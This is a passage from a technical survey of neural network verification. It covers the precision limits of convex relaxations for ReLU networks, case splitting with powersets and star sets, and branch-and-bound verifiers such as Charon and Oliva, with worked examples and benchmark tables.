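With all lower slopes at 0, the lower bound is now exactly 0. The two chords add up to x + 6, so the upper bound of 9 is also exact. Baader and colleagues build a network with exact bounds for any convex function by starting from the function's minimum and making each ReLU active on the side of its breakpoint away from that minimum. This gives only one network per function, but the triangle relaxation is precise for more. For example, it bounds −x + 2·ReLU(x), another way to write |x|, exactly, whereas a lower slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1 on the interval from −1 to 1. For a convex function with k breakpoints, each ReLU can be active on either side of its breakpoint, so the triangle relaxation is precise for 2ᵏ networks of this form. Baader and colleagues suspect that this would make good networks easier to find in training, if the optimisation problems that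 come with tighter relaxations can be solved.

For the multi-neuron row, one hidden layer is enough. The output is then a linear function of the input and the ReLU outputs, and the relaxation computes the convex hull of the combinations that can occur, which is the smallest convex set containing them. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, so the relaxation's bound is exact. This argument holds for any number of inputs, but with several inputs, one hidden layer can't compute every piecewise-linear function.

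The result in the last row comes from a single function, max(x₁, x₂). It is convex and never falls when an input rises, so it belongs to every class in the table. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation is not precise for any finite ReLU network that computes this function.

The proof uses a small square around a point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Such a square exists because a finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Inside the square, Baader and colleagues merge the ReLUs one after another without loosening the triangle bounds, until only x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is left. This is the max network from the earlier section, whose upper bound on the unit square was 1.5 instead of 1. On a square of side s around a point on the diagonal, its bound is too high by s/2,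 so the original network's bound must be too high by at least s/2.

The square can be tiny, in which case the error can be tiny too. By the approximation theorem of the last section, for any tolerance, some network close to max has bounds within that tolerance of the true range, even with interval analysis. So the result of Baader and colleagues rules out exact bounds on all boxes but still allows close ones. The triangle relaxation's failure here still seems odd, because max is increasing, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its range there.

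### Relaxing a ReLU over all its inputs

The triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(v) using only the value of v = x₁ − x₂, regardless of which x₁ and x₂ produced it. In the max network, all of the error comes from losing this information.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, instead compute the convex hull of a ReLU's output together with all the inputs to its weighted sum. For r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, the upper side of the hull depends only on the values at the four corners. These are 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the other three, which gives

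r ≤ x₁ and r ≤ 1 − x₂.

The chord bound, r ≤ (x₁ + 1 − x₂)/2, is the average of these two bounds. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their average, so the two bounds together are at least as tight as the chord. The second bound, r ≤ 1 − x₂, gives x₂ + r ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum of the output.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) derive the same two inequalities for this network in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. They also treat the maximum of d numbers by nesting, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃). The inner maximum doesn't depend on x₃, so the second step is again a maximum over a box, and the bounds remain exact. The argument works on every box, not just the unit square, so this relaxation gives exact bounds on all of them, which the triangle relaxation provably can't do.

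The terms "single-neuron" and "multi-neuron" are used inconsistently. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their method a single-neuron relaxation because it handles one ReLU at a time, whereas Mao and colleagues count nearly the same construction as multi-neuron. The older k-ReLU method is a multi-neuron relaxation by any definition, but it gives no improvement on the max network, which has only one unstable ReLU, so the method reduces to the triangle relaxation for every k. Improving on the triangle here depends on whether the relaxation takes the separate inputs of the weighted sum into account.

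For this extra precision, a ReLU with n inputs can need up to ⌈n/2⌉ times "n choose ⌈n/2⌉" upper inequalities, which is 1,260 for ten inputs and about 5·10³⁰ for a hundred. To avoid listing them all, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues first solve the linear program with triangles, then find for each ReLU the inequality that the solution violates most, add it, and solve again. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to n. They also show that for a single ReLU, the gap between the triangle's upper bound and theirs can grow in proportion to n.

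### All neurons of a layer at once

One can go further and relax all the neurons in a layer together, using the smallest convex set that contains their joint inputs and outputs. Mao and colleagues call this relaxation P₁. It starts from the convex set computed for the previous layer, and no other layer-by-layer relaxation can be more precise. P₁ is exact for networks with one hidden layer, by the argument about linear functions above, but Mao and colleagues show that it is not exact in general for networks with two.

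Their example takes x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

If both ReLUs are active, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is active, it can reach 2. The square therefore lands on a triangle with two spikes: the points with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and neither coordinate negative, plus the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The second hidden layer and the output compute

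f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

with two ReLUs for each absolute value. On the triangle f equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On the first spike it equals u₁, on the second u₂, and both are at least 1 there. The true minimum is 1.

The corner (−1, −1) of the square maps to (2, 0), and (−1, 1) maps to (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points must contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where f is 0. The lower bound from P₁ is therefore at most 0, and it is exactly 0 because f is a sum of ReLUs. The specification f > ½, for example, is true, but no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove it, however many neurons the relaxation considers together.

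The constraints on the second layer can't exclude the point (1, 1), because they have to be valid for every point that the first layer's relaxation allows. The relaxation doesn't record that no input produces (1, 1). In general, if a network applies f₁ and then f₂, the lower bound from P₁ is at most the minimum of f₂ on the convex hull of f₁'s outputs.

Mao and colleagues prove that the error is unbounded. For every set of inputs that is a polytope with more than one point, and for every number T, some network has a true minimum that exceeds the bound from P₁ by at least T. The relative error is more informative, since multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies both the error and the true range by 1,000. A smaller network illustrates this relative error. For x between −1 and 1, let the first hidden layer compute u = ReLU(x) and pass x along unchanged. Let the second hidden layer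 compute w = ReLU(x), and let the output be u − w, which is always 0. After the first layer, P₁ allows (x, u) to be anywhere in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). That triangle contains (0, ½), and at x = 0 the second layer correctly gives w = 0, so the bounds on the output are [0, ½]. If both ReLUs were in the same layer, P₁ would preserve the equality u = w and return exactly 0.

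Mao and colleagues prove a general version with networks whose output varies. For every factor T, there is a network whose computed range is at least T times as wide as its true range.

### Several layers at once

In the last example, a relaxation that covers both hidden layers together would capture the equality of u and w. More generally, let Pᵣ be the relaxation that computes the convex hull of all values in every window of r consecutive layers. If r equals the network's depth L, Pᵣ is exact, but computing it is no easier than solving the original problem. The interesting case is a window that covers most but not all of the network.

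Mao and colleagues show that this fails for any fixed share of the layers below 100 per cent. They take a network that P₁ can't handle and insert identity layers, which pass their inputs on unchanged, between f₁ and f₂. The function stays the same, but with enough of these layers, no window reaches from f₁ to f₂. The relaxation may still treat f₁ and f₂ exactly, but it can pass only the convex hull of f₁'s outputs from one to the other, so the point (1, 1) reappears.

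The network doesn't have to be very deep. Mao and colleagues count each weighted sum and each ReLU step as a layer, so the network with the two spikes has five layers, two before the cut and three after it. If the windows cover half the depth, seven identity layers are enough, because the network then has 12 layers and a window of 6 can't span the gap. If the windows cover 90 per cent of the depth, 55 identity layers are enough, giving a depth of 60 and windows of 54.

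The theorem applies to relaxations of the network as written, since a verifier could undo this construction by deleting identity layers before it starts. It still rules out any guarantee of exact bounds that depends only on the share of layers covered. Mao and colleagues extend the result to the sigmoid and tanh, and propose calling the barrier "universal convex" because "single-neuron" no longer describes it. Their 2026 revision also comes with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is welcome because the first proof that verification is NP-complete had gaps.

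Mao and colleagues conclude that no convex relaxation can be a complete verifier by itself, but their definitions cover only linear constraints on neuron values, with each constraint spanning a limited number of consecutive layers. Semidefinite relaxations fall outside these definitions because their variables for products of neurons can carry more information from one layer to the next than a convex hull does. A semidefinite relaxation of polynomial size still cannot be complete unless P = NP, because verification is NP-hard. The result of Mao and colleagues does not depend on P ≠ NP, and it applies even to relaxations that would take far too long to compute.

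### An equivalent network with exact bounds

The barrier applies to a fixed network, but it can be avoided by replacing that network with another that computes the same function on the input set. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network f and every polytope X of inputs, there is a network that agrees with f on X and for which P₁ returns the exact minimum and maximum on X.

The proof appends a clipping step. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of f on X, and let y be the output of f. The new network returns

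m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which equals y as long as y lies between m and n. Whatever y is, the first ReLU exceeds the second by at least 0 and at most n − m. These are linear inequalities, so they also hold on the convex hull that P₁ computes, and the final bounds are m and n even if the bounds on y were terrible.

Mao and colleagues say that this is not a practical method, because it requires knowing m and n beforehand. They value the theorem for what it implies about expressivity. Every continuous piecewise-linear function has a network that P₁ bounds exactly, whereas Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any network for a function as simple as max(x₁, x₂). Mao and colleagues say in their abstract that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve completeness by such transformations.

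But the two theorems make different demands. Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box, with one network for all of them. Mao and colleagues fix X first and may choose a different network for each X. Under that weaker demand, plain interval analysis succeeds too, but it needs a different clip. If intervals place y between l and u, where l ≤ m and u ≥ n, they treat the two ReLUs in the clip above as independent and return [m − (u − n), u]. The nested clip from the last section, written here as

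n − ReLU((n − m) − ReLU(y − m)),

computes the same function, and its interval bounds are exactly [m, n]. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as intervals, so it is exact here as well.

The max network illustrates both points. On the unit square, m = 0 and n = 1. The table gives this network's bounds on that square and on the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and ½.

| Network for max(x₁, x₂) | Relaxation | Inputs in [0, 1] | Inputs in [0, ½] |
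|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Original | Triangle | [0, 1.5] | [0, 0.75] |
| Original | P₁ | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| With the clip from the proof | Intervals | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| With the nested clip | Intervals | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| With the nested clip | Triangle | [0, 1] | [0, 0.75] |
| True range | | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |

Interval and triangle relaxations are exact on [0, 1]², the square for which the clip was built, so max has a network that single-neuron relaxations bound exactly on that square. They are inexact on the smaller square, and the theorem of Baader and colleagues implies that they must be inexact on some box.

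The clip doesn't make P₁ precise on every box either. Take u and w from the constant network above and let k(x) = x + 4u − 4w, which always equals x. On the interval from −1 to 1, P₁ gives an upper bound of 2, which a clip at −1 and 1 lowers to the correct value of 1. On the interval from −½ to ½, P₁ gives an upper bound of 1, but the correct value is ½. The clip doesn't lower this bound because 1 is within its limits.

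So the transformation theorem, as stated, does not separate multi-neuron relaxations from single-neuron ones. The unclipped max network does separate them, because the multi-neuron bounds on it are exact on every box. The result in the multi-neuron row for functions of one variable also separates multi-neuron relaxations, at least from interval relaxations. Neither paper settles whether every continuous piecewise-linear function of several variables can be represented by a single network on which P₁ is exact on every box.

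Mao and colleagues argue that training with multi-neuron relaxations may work better than today's certified training, because every piecewise-linear function can be represented by some network that these relaxations bound exactly. Interval bounds can also do this on a single fixed box. But training has to produce one network with good bounds on thousands of boxes, so the max example supports their suggestion better than the general theorem does. They did not test the suggestion experimentally.

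### Errors on trained networks

The theorems guarantee that every relaxation they cover gives poor bounds for some network. The proofs construct these networks by hand, choosing an f₂ that takes its extreme value at a point f₁ can't produce. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce or prevent this. The error in a given case depends on how far the convex hulls extend beyond the values that occur, and on how later layers transform the excess. When no ReLU is unstable, there is no excess, and even the triangle program is exact. P₁ can also be exact with unstable ReLUs if the values after each layer form a convex set.

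Tjandraatmadja and colleagues measured the gain from using relaxations tighter than the triangle relaxation on trained networks. They tested their inequalities in two verifiers, one that computes fast linear bounds and one that solves a linear program, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding misclassified ones. The table gives the number of images verified. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on how many any verifier could verify.

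| Network | ε | Linear bounds | Same, with new inequalities | Triangle program | Same, with new inequalities | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained on attacked images | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

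On the first network, the new inequalities more than doubled the number of images the triangle program could verify. The fast version also verified more images than the triangle program on three of these four networks, and on the first it took about 9 seconds per image, compared with 50 for the triangle program. So the single-neuron barrier did limit verification on networks trained without certification, and a change that needed fairly little computation overcame it. On the network with certified training there was much less to gain, which fits the pattern Salman and colleagues had found a year earlier. A multi-neuron method called kPoly, which groups several ReLUs of one layer, verified 441 images on the first network and 506 on the second, so the two methods were about equally effective. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that one could combine them.

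These results are from 2020 and cover small networks, and they leave many images undecided. On the first network, 413 images are neither verified nor successfully attacked. Some of them may have counterexamples that the attack missed. Others are robust, but the relaxation was too loose to verify them. The theorems do not determine how many of these robust images P₁ would verify and how many would still fail because of the universal barrier. Finding out would require computing P₁ on a trained network, and the convex hulls are already too complicated for that with a hundred neurons in a layer.

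## What is gained by keeping cases apart

A convex enclosure contains every point between any two of its points, and most of the imprecision in the last section came from those extra points. A union of convex shapes can leave them out. If one part of the input set leads to the point (2, 0) at a hidden layer and another part leads to (0, 2), a verifier with a separate shape for each part does not have to include (1, 1). In disjunctive refinement, the verifier replaces one enclosing shape with a union of several and analyses each one separately. With polytopes, finitely many cases remove the error completely, so the practical question is how many cases a proof needs.

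### Finite sets of shapes

People who analyse ordinary programs faced this problem before people who verify neural networks did. Arceri, Mastroeni and Zaffanella (2022) explain in *Decoupling the ascending and descending phases in Abstract Interpretation* that many abstract domains cannot describe "either this or that", so they lose precision when the analysis merges two branches of a program. A ReLU is a small program with two branches that merge in this way.

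The general remedy is disjunctive completion, which extends a domain so that it can also represent unions of its shapes. A computer can store only finitely many shapes, so verifiers use a special case, the finite powerset. Each element of the finite powerset is a finite set S of shapes from the original domain, and it stands for their union. In the definition that Arceri and colleagues use:

- no shape in S is empty or lies inside another shape in S;
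- S₁ is at least as precise as S₂ if every shape in S₁ lies inside a single shape in S₂;
- to join S₁ and S₂, one collects all their shapes and drops those that lie inside others.

This comparison is stricter than comparing the unions. The intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] together cover [0, 2], but {[0, 2]} does not count as at least as precise as {[0, 1], [1, 2]}, because neither short interval contains the long one. Comparing shapes in pairs is easy, but one region can then have several representations, some with more shapes than necessary.

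Most other operations need no new theory. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification*, by Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, describes how to lift each one from the original domain by applying it to every shape and then dropping redundant shapes.

Keeping cases apart can give tighter bounds, as the absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows. For x between −1 and 1, interval analysis bounds this sum by [0, 2]. If the input range is split at 0, the two ReLU outputs lie in the box {0} × [0, 1] on the left half and in [0, 1] × {0} on the right half. In each box the sum lies in [0, 1], which is exact. The smallest single box containing both is the unit square, where the upper bound is 2 again.

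Bagnara and colleagues give an example from a task scheduler. One kind of task arrives at most once every 10 seconds and takes 4 seconds. Another arrives at most once every 20 seconds, takes 8 seconds and interrupts the first kind. An analysis with one convex polyhedron per program location cannot show that at most two tasks of the first kind are ever pending, but an analysis with finite sets of polyhedra can. When the researchers merged each set into a single polyhedron at the end, the bound still held. The property was convex, and only the intermediate steps of the proof needed a union. Bounds on a network's output are usually convex too, with unions needed only in the intermediate steps.

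### Where the cases come from

In neural network verification, "splitting into cases" can mean four different things.

The specification itself may contain a union. The head-on property for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for example, leaves out intruders with ψ ≤ −3.10. Whoever wants to include them can state a second box and verify the two one after the other. The property holds on the union exactly when it holds on each box, so nothing is lost and the costs simply add up. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that finitely many polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded input set as accurately as one likes. (For a proof, the polytopes have to cover the whole set.)

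An "or" in the postcondition is harder to verify. The head-on property requires at least one of four other scores to be below the score for "clear of conflict". The lower score may be the one for strong left at some inputs and the one for strong right at others. If no single score is lower on the whole input set, a verifier that checks the four separately on that set fails. It can succeed by dividing the set into parts and proving, for each part, that one particular score is lower throughout.

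In the simplest kind of refinement, the verifier itself divides the input set, usually a box, into smaller boxes and runs the whole analysis again on each. The specification doesn't change. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, so some unstable ReLUs become stable.

A verifier can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input v. It creates one subproblem with the constraint v ≤ 0, where the ReLU returns 0, and one with v ≥ 0, where the ReLU returns v. The network inputs that satisfy such a constraint generally don't form a box, because v depends on many of the network's input variables.

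The verifier can keep a powerset, here a set of shapes, during propagation. It starts with one shape, cuts it somewhere inside the network, and carries the pieces forward together, so it analyzes the layers before the cut only once. If the number of pieces exceeds a limit, the verifier has to merge some of them, which brings back part of the error that the cut removed.

### Exact unions and star sets

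A weighted sum maps a polytope to a polytope. A ReLU layer maps a polytope to a finite union of polytopes, because cutting the polytope along v = 0 for every unstable ReLU leaves pieces on which the layer is linear. A verifier that carries all the pieces through every layer obtains the exact output set. The universal convex barrier does not apply because the union need not be convex.

Zonotopes are not suitable for this. They are symmetric about their centre, and cutting one usually leaves pieces that aren't. A square cut along its diagonal, for example, leaves two triangles. Star sets avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues define a convex star set as all points

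z = c + α₁r₁ + … + α_l r_l, with Cα ≤ d,

where c is a centre, the rᵢ are fixed vectors, and the inequalities Cα ≤ d confine the coefficients α to a polytope. If they only require every αᵢ to lie between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope. A weighted sum changes c and the rᵢ, and a cut adds one row to C and d, so both operations are exact. If α is the network's input, each star also records which inputs lead to it, and a point that violates the specification immediately gives a counterexample.

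With k unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2ᵏ stars, but there are often fewer because not every combination of signs occurs. In the plane, n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, or 5,051 for 100 lines. The corresponding formula for five inputs and the 50 ReLUs in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network gives about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of signs. For an image with more pixels than the layer has ReLUs, the formula gives all 2ᵏ combinations.

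Depth can produce exponential growth even with a single input. Let

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), with x between 0 and 1.

This function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back, and only its second ReLU is unstable. Applying t L times in a row gives a zigzag with 2ᴸ linear pieces from only L unstable ReLUs. With L = 20, a verifier that uses star sets produces more than a million stars.

All of these stars have the same set of outputs, [0, 1]. A powerset that records only the current layer's values would drop the duplicates after each application of t and never hold more than two shapes. Dropping redundant shapes can therefore save an exponential amount of work, but it loses the record of which inputs produced which outputs.

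### Splitting the max network

The max network from the earlier sections shows how differently the domains benefit from a split. It computes

y = x₂ + r, with r = ReLU(v) and v = x₁ − x₂,

for x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The true maximum of y is 1, but without a split linear bounds gave 1.5 and intervals gave 2.

Splitting on the sign of v gives two cases. If v ≤ 0, then r = 0 and y = x₂. If v ≥ 0, then r = x₁ − x₂, and back-substitution gives y = x₂ + x₁ − x₂ = x₁. In both cases y has the range [0, 1], so linear bounds are exact when the two cases are kept apart.

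The same split does not tighten the interval bound. In the case v ≥ 0, interval analysis has x₂ in [0, 1] and r in [0, 1], so their sum is in [0, 2]. The constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ can't help, because the smallest box around the triangle where it holds is the whole square. Splitting helped with the absolute value because fixing the sign of x forces one of the two ReLU outputs to be 0, which intervals can represent. In the max network, the split only relates x₁ to x₂, and that relation is lost when each variable has its own interval.

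Intervals need smaller boxes instead. On a box with x₁ between a₁ and b₁ and x₂ between a₂ and b₂, the upper bound on r is max(0, b₁ − a₂), so the upper bound on y is

b₂ + max(0, b₁ − a₂),

which is the larger of b₂ and b₁ + (b₂ − a₂). Cut the square into n × n equal boxes. Then b₁ and b₂ are at most 1 and every box has height b₂ − a₂ = 1/n, so the bound is 1 + 1/n. A hundred boxes give 1.1, and no finite number gives exactly 1.

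Most of those hundred boxes are unnecessary. The excess depends on a box's height, not its width, because x₂ enters the computation twice, once directly and once through v. Ten horizontal strips, each covering the full range of x₁, also give 1.1. Fewer than ten boxes cannot do as well, because every box that touches the edge x₁ = 1 must have a height of at most 0.1.

With linear bounds, a different division works well. A small square of side s on the diagonal has an excess of s/2, and a box that lies entirely on one side of the diagonal has none. If the unit square is cut into quarters, only the quarter at the corner (1, 1) has a bound above 1. That quarter can be cut into quarters in turn, and so on. After three rounds there are ten boxes, and the bound is 1 + 1/16.

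The table compares the upper bounds. All the lower bounds are 0, which is exact.

| Cases | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two, by the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Ten strips of x₂ | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Ten boxes, smaller towards (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 10 × 10 boxes | 1.1 | 1.05 |

Proving y ≤ 1.2 with linear bounds takes two cases with a sign split, or seven boxes with repeated quartering. With intervals, it takes five strips. The gain from splitting therefore depends on the domain as well as the number of cases.

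The example has only two inputs. With d inputs, cutting each into n parts makes nᵈ boxes. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, cutting every range in half makes 32 boxes, few enough to check quickly. For an image of 784 pixels, it makes 2⁷⁸⁴. A verifier can try to cut only the inputs that matter, as with the strips, but an image classifier usually depends a little on very many pixels. The number of cases from sign splits depends on the number of unstable ReLUs instead of the number of inputs. The number of unstable ReLUs can also be large, but it shrinks as the input set gets smaller.

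### How many cases a proof needs

A tighter relaxation should need fewer cases. Mao and colleagues study this for P₁, the tightest relaxation that treats one layer at a time. Suppose that convex polytopes H₁, …, H_ν inside the input set together produce every output that the whole set produces, and that the network maps each Hₖ to a convex polytope at every layer. Then P₁ is exact on each Hₖ, because a convex set is its own convex hull. The smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound over all the Hₖ are therefore the network's true minimum and maximum.

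The two-spike network from the last section needs only three parts. It computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from two ReLU outputs u₁ and u₂. Its true minimum is 1, but P₁ returns 0. Split on the sign of the second ReLU's input, and where that input is positive, split on the sign of the first one's as well:

- If the second ReLU is inactive, u₂ = 0 and u₁ ranges from 0 to 2, which is a line segment.
- If only the second is active, the values form the corresponding segment for u₂.
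- If both are active, the values fill the triangle where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.

All three sets are convex, and P₁ finds the minimum of 1 on each.

Mao and colleagues call their condition necessary as well as sufficient. This is correct if the bounds have to be exact whatever the later layers compute, but not for every individual network. For example, one network computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, passes both unchanged through another hidden layer, and adds them. The pairs of values form an L, which isn't convex, but P₁ still gives the exact range of [0, 1] without any split.

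To compare relaxations, Mao and colleagues define a branch-and-bound procedure. It computes bounds for a subproblem and closes it if the bounds are guaranteed to be exact; otherwise it splits on the sign of an unstable ReLU. The partition complexity is the number of closed subproblems at the end, for the worst order of splits. They prove that P₁ never has a higher partition complexity than a single-neuron relaxation such as DeepPoly or the triangle, because any tree of splits that P₁ produces is the beginning of a possible tree for the single-neuron relaxation, which may then have to split further.

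The abstract says that single-neuron relaxations have "worse partition complexity", but the theorem shows only that P₁ needs no more cases than they do. If a network has no unstable ReLUs, both need only one case.

The result also depends on when each procedure may stop. P₁ may close a subproblem when the values at every layer form a convex polytope, but the single-neuron procedure must continue until every ReLU is stable, which takes at least six cases on the two-spike network. A verifier with a specification to prove can stop sooner. For f > ½, the triangle relaxation succeeds on the same three parts as P₁. Where u₁ or u₂ is 0, the corresponding absolute value is 1 and the other absolute value cannot be negative. Where both ReLUs are active, f is at least 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1.

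Mao and colleagues also give an example in which P₁ needs exponentially fewer cases, the nested maximum of d numbers from the last section. P₁ bounds this maximum exactly without splitting. The network that computes it has d − 1 unstable ReLUs, and all 2ᵈ⁻¹ combinations of their states occur. A verifier that uses DeepPoly and splits from the first ReLU onwards makes 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, because each split leaves two problems of the same kind with one fewer number. Image networks contain such computations in max-pooling layers, which take the maximum over small blocks of values.

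The order of splits makes an enormous difference here. Start at the last ReLU instead. The network's output is

x_d + ReLU(m − x_d), where m is the maximum of the first d − 1 numbers.

If the ReLU is inactive, the output is x_d, and its linear bounds are [0, 1] whatever the earlier ReLUs do, so a verifier that has to prove y ≤ 1 can close this case at once. If the ReLU is active, x_d cancels and the output is m, the maximum of d − 1 numbers. Repeating this gives d cases in total, which for 20 numbers means 20 cases instead of 524,288. A verifier with linear bounds and a good splitting order therefore avoids the exponential gap, which remains for a procedure that must make every ReLU stable or that splits in the wrong order.

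Finding the best set of splits is at least as hard as verification itself, which is coNP-complete. If the verifier solves a linear program in each case, splitting on every unstable ReLU proves any true specification, and no number of cases proves a false one. A method that always found the smallest sufficient number of cases, or reported that there is none, would therefore decide whether the specification is true. Because this is hard, verifiers choose their splits by rules of thumb or learn how to choose them.

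### AI² and Charon

AI², published in 2018, was an early verifier that let its user choose how many cases to keep. It offered intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra, each alone or in a bounded powerset. At an unstable ReLU, it cut the shape in two. The plain domain then merged the pieces, while the powerset kept them apart up to its limit.

Anderson and colleagues needed two zonotopes for their network with two scores, but one is enough with a better ReLU rule. Case splits and tighter relaxations can therefore substitute for each other, and which requires less computation depends on the network.

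A verifier quickly reaches a fixed limit on the number of pieces. If every unstable ReLU doubles the number of pieces, six of them fill a powerset of 64, and a layer in the networks of that time often had 100 neurons. After that, the verifier has to merge pieces at every further cut. It also uses up the limit on whichever cuts come first, whether or not they matter for the property.

Charon, the 2019 verifier by Anderson and colleagues, decides during the proof where to use more cases. It repeats four steps:

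1. Search the input region for a counterexample by following gradients. If x is the best point found, record by how much the correct class still leads there.
2. If the lead is zero or negative, stop and report x as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise choose a domain (intervals or zonotopes) and a number of shapes to keep, and try to prove the property on the region.
4. If that fails, cut the region in two along one input and start again on each part.

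In one example, Charon verifies a network that computes "exclusive or" on the square where both inputs are between 0.3 and 0.7. Zonotopes are not precise enough to prove the property on the whole square, so Charon splits it at x₁ = 0.5. Zonotopes are then enough for the left half. Charon splits the right half again at x₂ = 0.42. Intervals are enough for the lower piece, but the upper piece needs zonotopes. The finished proof has three cases and uses two abstract domains.

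A learned policy makes the choices in steps 3 and 4. It uses four features, including the size of the lead at x and x's distance from the centre of the region. For the cut, it considers only two inputs, the one with the widest range and the one with the most influence on the correct class's score. Every cut holds one input at a constant value, because slanted cuts can produce regions that intervals and zonotopes cannot represent. This also rules out the diagonal cut that was ideal for the max network. Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network and then used it on image classifiers.

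Charon always terminates if it is changed to report a point as a counterexample whenever the correct class leads by at most a small number δ. Some reported counterexamples then only come close to violating the property. The proof assumes that each cut reduces the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor. Never cutting at the region's boundary is not enough to ensure this, although Anderson and colleagues say it is. If one keeps halving a unit square along the same input, its diameter never falls below 1. The cuts have to reach every input with a wide range, and halving the diameter of a cube with d inputs by halving each side takes 2ᵈ boxes, so the guarantee of termination has little practical value for large images.

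Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with AI² on 602 problems for seven networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR images. Each input set contained brightened versions of an image, in which every pixel above a threshold could take any value from its original value up to the maximum and the other pixels stayed fixed. Each tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. They did not have access to the original AI², so they reimplemented it with the same library that Charon uses. They ran it once with plain zonotopes and once with powersets of up to 64 zonotopes.

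| Compared with | Additional problems Charon solved | Charon's speed on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI², plain zonotopes | 84.7% | 1.12 times as fast |
| AI², up to 64 zonotopes | 59.7% | 6.15 times as fast |

By these percentages, the powerset, which kept up to 64 cases everywhere, solved only about 16 per cent more problems than plain zonotopes (1.847/1.597 ≈ 1.16). It seems to have been several times slower, although the two speed ratios come from different sets of problems. On the convolutional network, it ran out of time on every problem.

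Part of Charon's larger gain comes from finding counterexamples, which AI² cannot do, rather than from better case splits. Charon found 123 counterexamples on the six networks without convolutions, and these count as solved problems. A comparison with ReluVal leaves them out. ReluVal also cuts the input set, but it follows a fixed rule written by hand. Among the problems where the property holds, it solved between 35 and 70 per cent of those that Charon solved. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to Charon's learned policy. But ReluVal also uses a different abstract domain, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the choice of cuts.

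## Whether case splitting improves certification in practice

The powersets in the last section held at most 64 shapes. Current verifiers check thousands, sometimes billions, of cases for one property, and most use a search called branch and bound. They prove far more properties than can be proved from bounds without splitting. But a new tool usually also has faster code, better slopes or a better rule for choosing splits, so only part of its advantage comes from case splitting itself.

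### Branch and bound

Write the specification so that it holds when a margin f(x) is positive for every x in X. For local robustness, f is the score of the true class minus the score of one wrong class. The search then has six steps:

1. Put the whole input set on a list of open cases.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on f over it.
3. If the bound is positive, or if no input satisfies the case's constraints, close the case.
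4. Otherwise run the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If f is zero or negative there, stop and report a counterexample.
5. If it isn't, choose an input range or an unstable ReLU, split the case in two, and put both parts on the list.
6. Stop with a proof when the list is empty, or with "unknown" when time runs out.

Closing a case early (pruning) spares the verifier all the smaller cases inside it.

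*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example with two inputs. The bound on the whole square is −2.1, but the input behind it is not a real counterexample. One split gives bounds of −2 and −1.8, again without a counterexample. Splitting both parts gives 0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.4, and the case with the bound of −1.4 contains a real violation, found after seven bound computations in total. The paper's tool, Oliva, opens the case with the lowest bound first and finds the violation after five.

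On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as earlier tools on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. The speedups were mainly on properties that turned out to be false. To certify a true property, the verifier has to prove it in every case, so checking the cases in a better order finds counterexamples sooner but hardly helps certification.

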